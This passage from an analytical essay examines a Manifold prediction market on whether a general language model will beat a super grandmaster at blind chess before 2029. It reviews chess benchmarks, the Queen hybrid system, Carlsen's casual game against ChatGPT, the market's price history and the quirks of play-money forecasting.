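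The essay's best evidence for its diagnosis is that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without help and 73% of the time when given a list of them. This shows a serious weakness in that model, but it doesn't show that the model has no picture of the board, as the essay concedes at one point, because working out the legal moves is a further step after knowing where the pieces are. The 8% rate is also far from typical of the models near the top of Game Arena.

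For the market, the Princeton figure is the better guide to how well a model can play, and the ChessBench rating overstates how much illegal moves matter. One win is enough, so a model that forfeits a fifth of its games to illegal moves still has the other four fifths in which to get it.

### What chess puzzles measure

Testing a model on puzzles is much cheaper than having it play full games. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, contains 100 positions, each with a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. To create them, Epoch had a program play six random moves for each side, then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Epoch kept positions where the player had missed the only good move and discarded those where the answer was an obvious capture. The positions appear nowhere else, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

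When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of it. In October 2026 Epoch released a second version and re-ran every model it could, partly because several Claude configurations had often used up their text allowance without giving an answer. Now, when that happens, the program immediately prompts the model for its best move. Epoch says the new scores are similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, and it has stopped showing the old ones. A rise since December 2025 may therefore be partly due to the new procedure.

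Epoch also gave five human players 20 puzzles each. The two best solved 75%, although one had an American rating of 2400 and the other 2035. A player rated 2265 solved only half. Twenty puzzles per person are too few to tell whether a model that matches the best humans has the strength of a good club player or a strong master.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used harder scoring on 559 Lichess puzzles, some of which require up to five correct moves. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 32% at a low reasoning setting. Even when the prompt listed the legal moves, between 0.2% and 9% of the text-generating models' answers were illegal. Some of these were formatting errors, so an "illegal move" in a benchmark doesn't always mean the model has lost track of the board.

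A puzzle gives the model the exact position and guarantees that a good move exists. In a game, the model has to recognize when a position calls for a combination, choose among several reasonable moves in many quiet positions, and play on after its own errors. The difference between puzzle and game performance can be large. C1-4B, the chess-trained language model from Tang's puzzle comparison, lost all 32 games it played in Bhaskar and colleagues' engine matches.

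### Queen

The strongest player in the Princeton study is Queen, the study's own system, with an estimated rating of 2697. It combines a neural network from Leela Chess Zero with SmolLM3, a small general language model with three billion parameters. The Leela network plays at close to superhuman strength without search, but it can't explain its moves. SmolLM3 can write but had learned little chess.

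The Leela network reads the position from a FEN and turns it into a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Extra layers inside SmolLM3 use these numbers while it writes an analysis that ends with its move. Queen does not run Leela's search or get a move from Leela.

The researchers first trained the connecting layers with questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. They then trained Queen on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought its rating to 1782. In each of seven further rounds, Queen analysed the position after each of three promising moves, another language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position, and Queen learned to produce that explanation directly. The researchers used Stockfish to discard explanations that recommended worse moves than before.

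Novaknown's headline figure of 514 comes from a different comparison, in which Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the Leela network with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They tested this version at the early stage where the normal version was rated 1782, but did not put it through the seven later rounds, so nobody knows how strong it could have become. The 514 may not be a real estimate, because C1-4B got the same number for losing every game. Still, at that stage the version without Leela avoided a mistake on only 10% of tactical puzzles, compared with 74% for the normal version, so the Leela network was clearly essential.

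Queen doesn't simply copy Leela's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it picked Leela's favourite 46% of the time. That is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because a system that mostly followed Leela could easily choose another good move in such positions.

If Queen beat a super grandmaster, MP would have a hard decision. Some of the rules favour it:

- Its makers call it a "chess-language model" and contrast it with chess engines.
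- It uses no database, search program or code during the game, and the Leela network is part of its weights.

But MP would probably exclude Queen, because MP wanted to test general programs not built for chess, and much of Queen's strength comes from a network that others trained only to play chess. Queen also needs the position as a FEN, so somebody would have to convert the moves into one on every turn, which may break the blind condition. Bayesian's rules are clearer and would almost certainly exclude Queen, because its chess specialist is not a language model.

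The decision could matter because Queen might well win one game in a long series of casual ones. A player rated 2,697 would expect to score about 15% against an opponent rated 3,000 on Lichess.

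## How has the price moved, and what does it have to take into account?

In April 2023, two months after MP opened the market, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported a price of 34%. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter, thought his own estimate would be lower. Saved copies of the market's Manifold page, along with Accrue's list of MP's markets, give the price on some later dates.

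| Date | Price of YES | Total bets | Traders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 34% | Not given | Not given | Astral Codex Ten |
| December 2024 | 63% | Ṁ740,000 | 1,500 | Manifold |
| January 2025 | 67% | Ṁ800,000 | 1,500 | Manifold |
| July 2025 | 53% | Ṁ1.1 million | 1,800 | Manifold |
| February 2026 | 43% | Ṁ1.8 million | 2,100 | Manifold |
| March 2026 | 48% | Ṁ1.9 million | 2,100 | Manifold |
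| June 2026 | 42% | Ṁ1.9 million | 2,172 | Accrue |

Another copy, saved in October 2025, shows a price of 61%. Its betting total and comments match those of December 2024, so the price probably dates from around then.

Nobody has tied any of these moves to a particular model or test. Two traders who commented on the fall in the first half of 2025 believed the price had been too high all along. One was glad that "people with more liquidity", meaning more mana to bet, had arrived to bring it down to something reasonable. The other called the fall "a well overdue correction" and thought 25% or less would be right.

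Some individual traders responded to research. In late 2024, one bought Ṁ2,000 of NO and linked to Dynomight's finding that nearly every model played terribly. Another bought Ṁ450 of YES and quoted a paper in which language models reached grandmaster level by using search.

The latest fall in the price, from 48% in March 2026 to 42% in June, took little betting. The total bet was Ṁ1.9 million in both months, so roughly Ṁ100,000 at most was bet in between. The June price is too old to reflect Gemini 4 Carbon's chess results, which came out in November.

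### What has to happen for a YES

A YES resolution requires several conditions to be met. The percentages below are invented to show how these conditions combine. Each assumes the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| A general LLM comes within 200 rating points of a super grandmaster | 60% |
| A super grandmaster plays it before 2029 | 80% |
| They exchange moves in a way that MP accepts as blind chess | 80% |
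| MP accepts the game as serious | 90% |
| The model wins at least one such game | 90% |
| MP and the press accept the winner as an LLM | 95% |

Multiplying these six probabilities gives 30%. None of them looks pessimistic, but all six conditions are much less likely to hold together than any one is alone. The probabilities would have to average about 87% for the product to reach June's price of 42%.

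The blind condition could matter more than any of the others. If MP insisted that the grandmaster play without a board, and that cut the condition's probability from 80% to 30%, the product would drop to 11%.

Traders have argued most about whether a model will be strong enough. In 2024 AdamK pointed to a network with 270 million parameters that had learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations and, he said, played at grandmaster level without search. It was trained in nearly the same way as a language model, and its roughly 10 billion tokens of chess would be a tiny share of the data companies would soon be using. A general model could therefore learn to play very well if a company trained it on enough annotated chess. A trader called sbares replied that "grandmaster-level" was generous, and that an engine with search would be about 1,000 points stronger for a similar amount of computation.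 But an engine can be much weaker than Stockfish and still beat people, so the objection doesn't rule out AdamK's route.

IsaacCarruthers doubted that any company would bother to train an LLM on chess, because he thought the result would not be very interesting. He gave about 30% to somebody deliberately doing so and 1% to a general leap in reasoning. He gave another 5–10% to a hybrid that passes analysis to a separate program, but he assumed a hybrid would not count.

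In early 2026 a commenter who may have been MP (they wrote "our market") expected models to solve nearly all of Epoch AI's chess puzzles by late 2027. The commenter guessed that this would take only a good club player's strength, and called the market "too optimistic". The guess about strength looks low, since even the strongest players Epoch tested failed some of the puzzles. The commenter also pointed out that grandmasters can steer a game into positions the model handles badly, which puzzles cannot measure. Carlini's experiment with absurd opening moves suggests that this would have worked against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it is less clear whether it works against reasoning models.

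### Carlsen's game and the argument about playing blind

The trader John Faben thought the conditions were even less likely to be met together than separately. He argued that games in notation were entertaining because the models played random illegal moves. Once a model became challenging, he expected people to play it in some other format, and he saw no reason for a super grandmaster to play it blindfold. Even in most futures where LLMs are better than super grandmasters, he doubted that an LLM would ever publicly beat one in a blindfold game.

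MP answered that Magnus Carlsen had already played such a game. Carlsen posted the screenshots on X on 10 July 2025 with the caption "I sometimes get bored while traveling" (Ngo, 2025, *Magnus Carlsen, world's number one chess player, defeats ChatGPT in chess match*).

Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen forces ChatGPT to resign in chess game* (2025) reports that the game lasted 53 moves. Carlsen seems to have had Black, because ChatGPT later praised his handling of the Philidor Defence, an opening for Black. ChatGPT lost all its pawns, and Carlsen lost no pieces. ChatGPT then resigned "as agreed" and told him that he had fulfilled his "win condition", so Carlsen had apparently set a condition earlier in the chat for ending the game.

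Carlsen told ChatGPT that it had played the opening really well and made an interesting piece sacrifice, but had failed to follow it up. He also asked it to estimate his rating, and it suggested 1800–2000 in classical chess, about 900 to 1,100 points below his peak of 2882. Onmanorama (2025) noted that he appeared not to have logged in, so ChatGPT would not have known who he was.

Another trader explained to MP that Faben meant Carlsen played only because it was "inconceivable that he would lose", and that he would be less likely to play blindfold if he expected a close match. This is a fair answer, because one relaxed game against a weak opponent is little evidence of whether Carlsen would risk an embarrassing loss to a strong one.

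But Faben's argument assumes that the grandmaster knows how strong the model is. Carlsen played in a chat window in his free time, without an organiser or an invitation. If a new model could win one game in twenty, a super grandmaster playing it casually might lose before learning how strong it was. The loss would then have to become public, and players may be less eager to post their losses than their wins.

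Around the start of 2025, before Carlsen's game, a trader called AdamK described the market as a countdown to the day when a leading AI company trained a reasoning model on chess. Another trader, AdriaGarrigaAlonso, added that it also depended on whether a super grandmaster was "bored enough" to play.

There are other signs that top players might take part. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura, live from the Kaggle Game Arena AI chess* lists Nakamura and Carlsen as commentators on the 2025 tournament between language models. FIDE's *Carlsen and Nakamura dazzle Barcelona with blindfold chess show at ICE 2026* (2026) describes a blindfold exhibition game between them at a casino industry fair, though it calls the format rare. An AI company could presumably arrange something similar. In 2024, someone told a trader called DavidSpies that developers would want the result and that "the problem is getting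 a GM to do it".

One trader pointed out that a grandmaster streaming a game might open a board on screen to help viewers follow it, and would then technically no longer be playing blind.

Playing without a board would also make the grandmaster easier to beat. ChinmayTheMathGuy guessed that it would lower the grandmaster's strength by about 200 rating points, for example from 2700 to 2500. A drop of that size would raise Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated score against a super grandmaster from 3–6% to about 9–17%. He thought this would move the market by only one or two percentage points, because he expected several super grandmasters to play several games anyway. JimHays replied that the requirement to play without a board mattered mainly because it made such a game less likely to happen.

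### One win is enough

The six conditions above leave out the possibility that a weaker model wins by luck. The table gives such a model's chance of winning at least one game, assuming the games are independent and equally hard to win.

| Chance of winning each game | 10 games | 50 games | 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |

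The best model may now have close to a 2% chance of winning each game. Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated score of 3–6% includes draws, so it would fit with winning about 2% of games. At that rate, 50 qualifying games would be more likely than not to produce a YES, even without further progress.

The calculation overstates the model's chances because it treats the chance of winning each game as known. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be 4% or zero, perhaps depending on whether grandmasters find a reliable way to confuse the model. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one win in 50 games falls from 64% to 43%. Games against the same opponent are also not independent, since a grandmaster who finds a weakness can exploit it again.

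The larger doubt is how many games will be played. In 2024 one trader argued that an LLM would almost certainly win at least one of 10,000 games, but did not expect anybody to play that many. IsaacCarruthers asked why grandmasters would play thousands of games against a model that wasn't already known for its chess. A few players could get through fifty games in an afternoon of blitz if the model replied quickly enough. However, the traders cite only one game by a super grandmaster, Carlsen's.

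### Prices for easier questions

Bayesian's market, which has no blind condition, should have a higher price than MP's. It stood at 55% in about June 2025 and at 62% in August or later, while MP's was at 53% in July. The small gap in the summer could mean that traders expected MP to be lenient about the board. It could also mean nothing, because Bayesian's market had only about Ṁ12,000 in bets, and at most about Ṁ1,000 in new bets moved its price by seven points between the two dates.

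In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja forecasts an 80% chance that a general frontier language model will beat a super grandmaster by the end of 2028. That is almost twice the June price of MP's market. Khoja's question does not mention blind chess, but the blind condition in MP's market does not easily explain such a large difference unless MP reads it strictly.

In the Manifold market *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess*, people bet on whether particular models will beat the market's creator, mr_mino, when they come out. He is rated about 1900 by FIDE, which makes him much weaker than a super grandmaster. He plays one rapid game as White against each model, and on every turn he gives it the moves in PGN and the position in FEN. The model may not use tools, and it loses if it makes a third illegal move. If he thinks the model's position is hopeless, he asks a friend to confirm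 this and then claims the win.

He won all of these games, most of them easily:

- **Claude Opus 4.5** played badly throughout and was checkmated on move 30.
- **GPT-5.2** lost a piece. He judged it no better than its predecessor, and still considered the older GPT-4.5 to be OpenAI's best chess player.
- **Claude Opus 4.6** went wrong in the opening.
- **GPT-5.4** made an early mistake and never recovered, though he thought it slightly better than the earlier GPT-5 models.
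- **Muse Spark**, from Meta, became the first model to lose through illegal moves. It insisted on a capture even after he had told it that the move was illegal.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** played well until it blundered a bishop on move 15.
- **DeepSeek V4** blundered a piece in the opening. Bettors had given it almost no chance.
- **GPT-5.5** came closest. He missed a chance to win a piece, and the model then missed a way into an endgame with an extra pawn.

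One game per model is a small sample, but the games are a useful check on the benchmarks because the opponent is a human with a FIDE rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, which may well be stronger, did not play in any of them.

mr_mino has converted his market's prices into ratings by turning the Elo formula around. If p is the expected score against him, the model's rating is

1900 + 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

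The table gives the ratings he calculated from earlier prices, and the same calculation for the prices of April 2026.

| Any model announced before | Earlier price | His rating | April 2026 price | Rating by the same formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 1900 | 21% | 1670 |
| 2028 | 69% | 2039 | 46% | 1872 |
| 2029 | 85% | 2202 | 78% | 2120 |
| 2030 | 91% | 2302 | 79% | 2130 |

He regards his figures as upper bounds, because he may play several models in a year and a single loss settles the question for that year and all later ones. A model rated 2120 would score about 3% against an opponent rated 2700. Taken literally, these prices make a YES in MP's market look unlikely unless many games are played.

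However, a price of 78% could reflect either confidence in a modest improvement or a gamble on a large one. Bettors would arrive at it if they were sure that the best model of 2028 would be rated 2120, but also if they saw a 78% chance of a model that beats everybody and a 22% chance of one that still loses to mr_mino. Only the second belief fits easily with a price above 40% in MP's market, which has the same deadline. Together, the two prices imply that if any model beats a player rated 1900 by then, there is a better than even chance that one also beats a super grandmaster.

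### Play money and the long wait

The prices in both markets may simply be inaccurate. In April 2026, mr_mino's market gave an 80% chance to a win by any open-weights model announced before 2030 and a 79% chance to a win by any model. The first cannot be more likely than the second. If real money were at stake, somebody would probably have corrected even this small error. Unlike MP, mr_mino also bets on his own market, and several of his comments appear beside purchases of NO worth between Ṁ1,000 and Ṁ7,949.

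Manifold's play-money prices can be informative. Astral Codex Ten describes a comparison by Nikos Bosse of 64 questions that appeared on both Manifold and Metaculus, a forecasting site. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, for which 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Manifold scored 0.107 and Metaculus 0.084. But those questions had all been settled by April 2023, so they are weak evidence of how accurate prices are for an event almost six years away.

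Distant deadlines discourage people from correcting a price. A trader who bought shares in June 2026 might have to wait two and a half years for the payout. If the same mana could grow by 20% a year in other markets, a payout of Ṁ1 in January 2029 would be worth only Ṁ0.63 in June 2026. At a price of 42%, buying YES would then make sense only for traders who put the chance above 66%, and buying NO only for those who put it below 9%. Traders in between would do better to bet elsewhere, so the price could stay at 42% even if most of them thought it was wrong.

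Traders can shorten the wait by selling early, but then they are betting partly on what others will believe. One holder of YES planned to sell by late 2026 or 2027 if models still could not keep track of the board. Others have run short of mana. In 2024 one trader sold Ṁ652 of NO to fund other bets while still expecting the market to resolve NO. A sale like that pushes up the price of YES even though the seller has not changed their mind. Another trader put off a purchase until a different market paid out.
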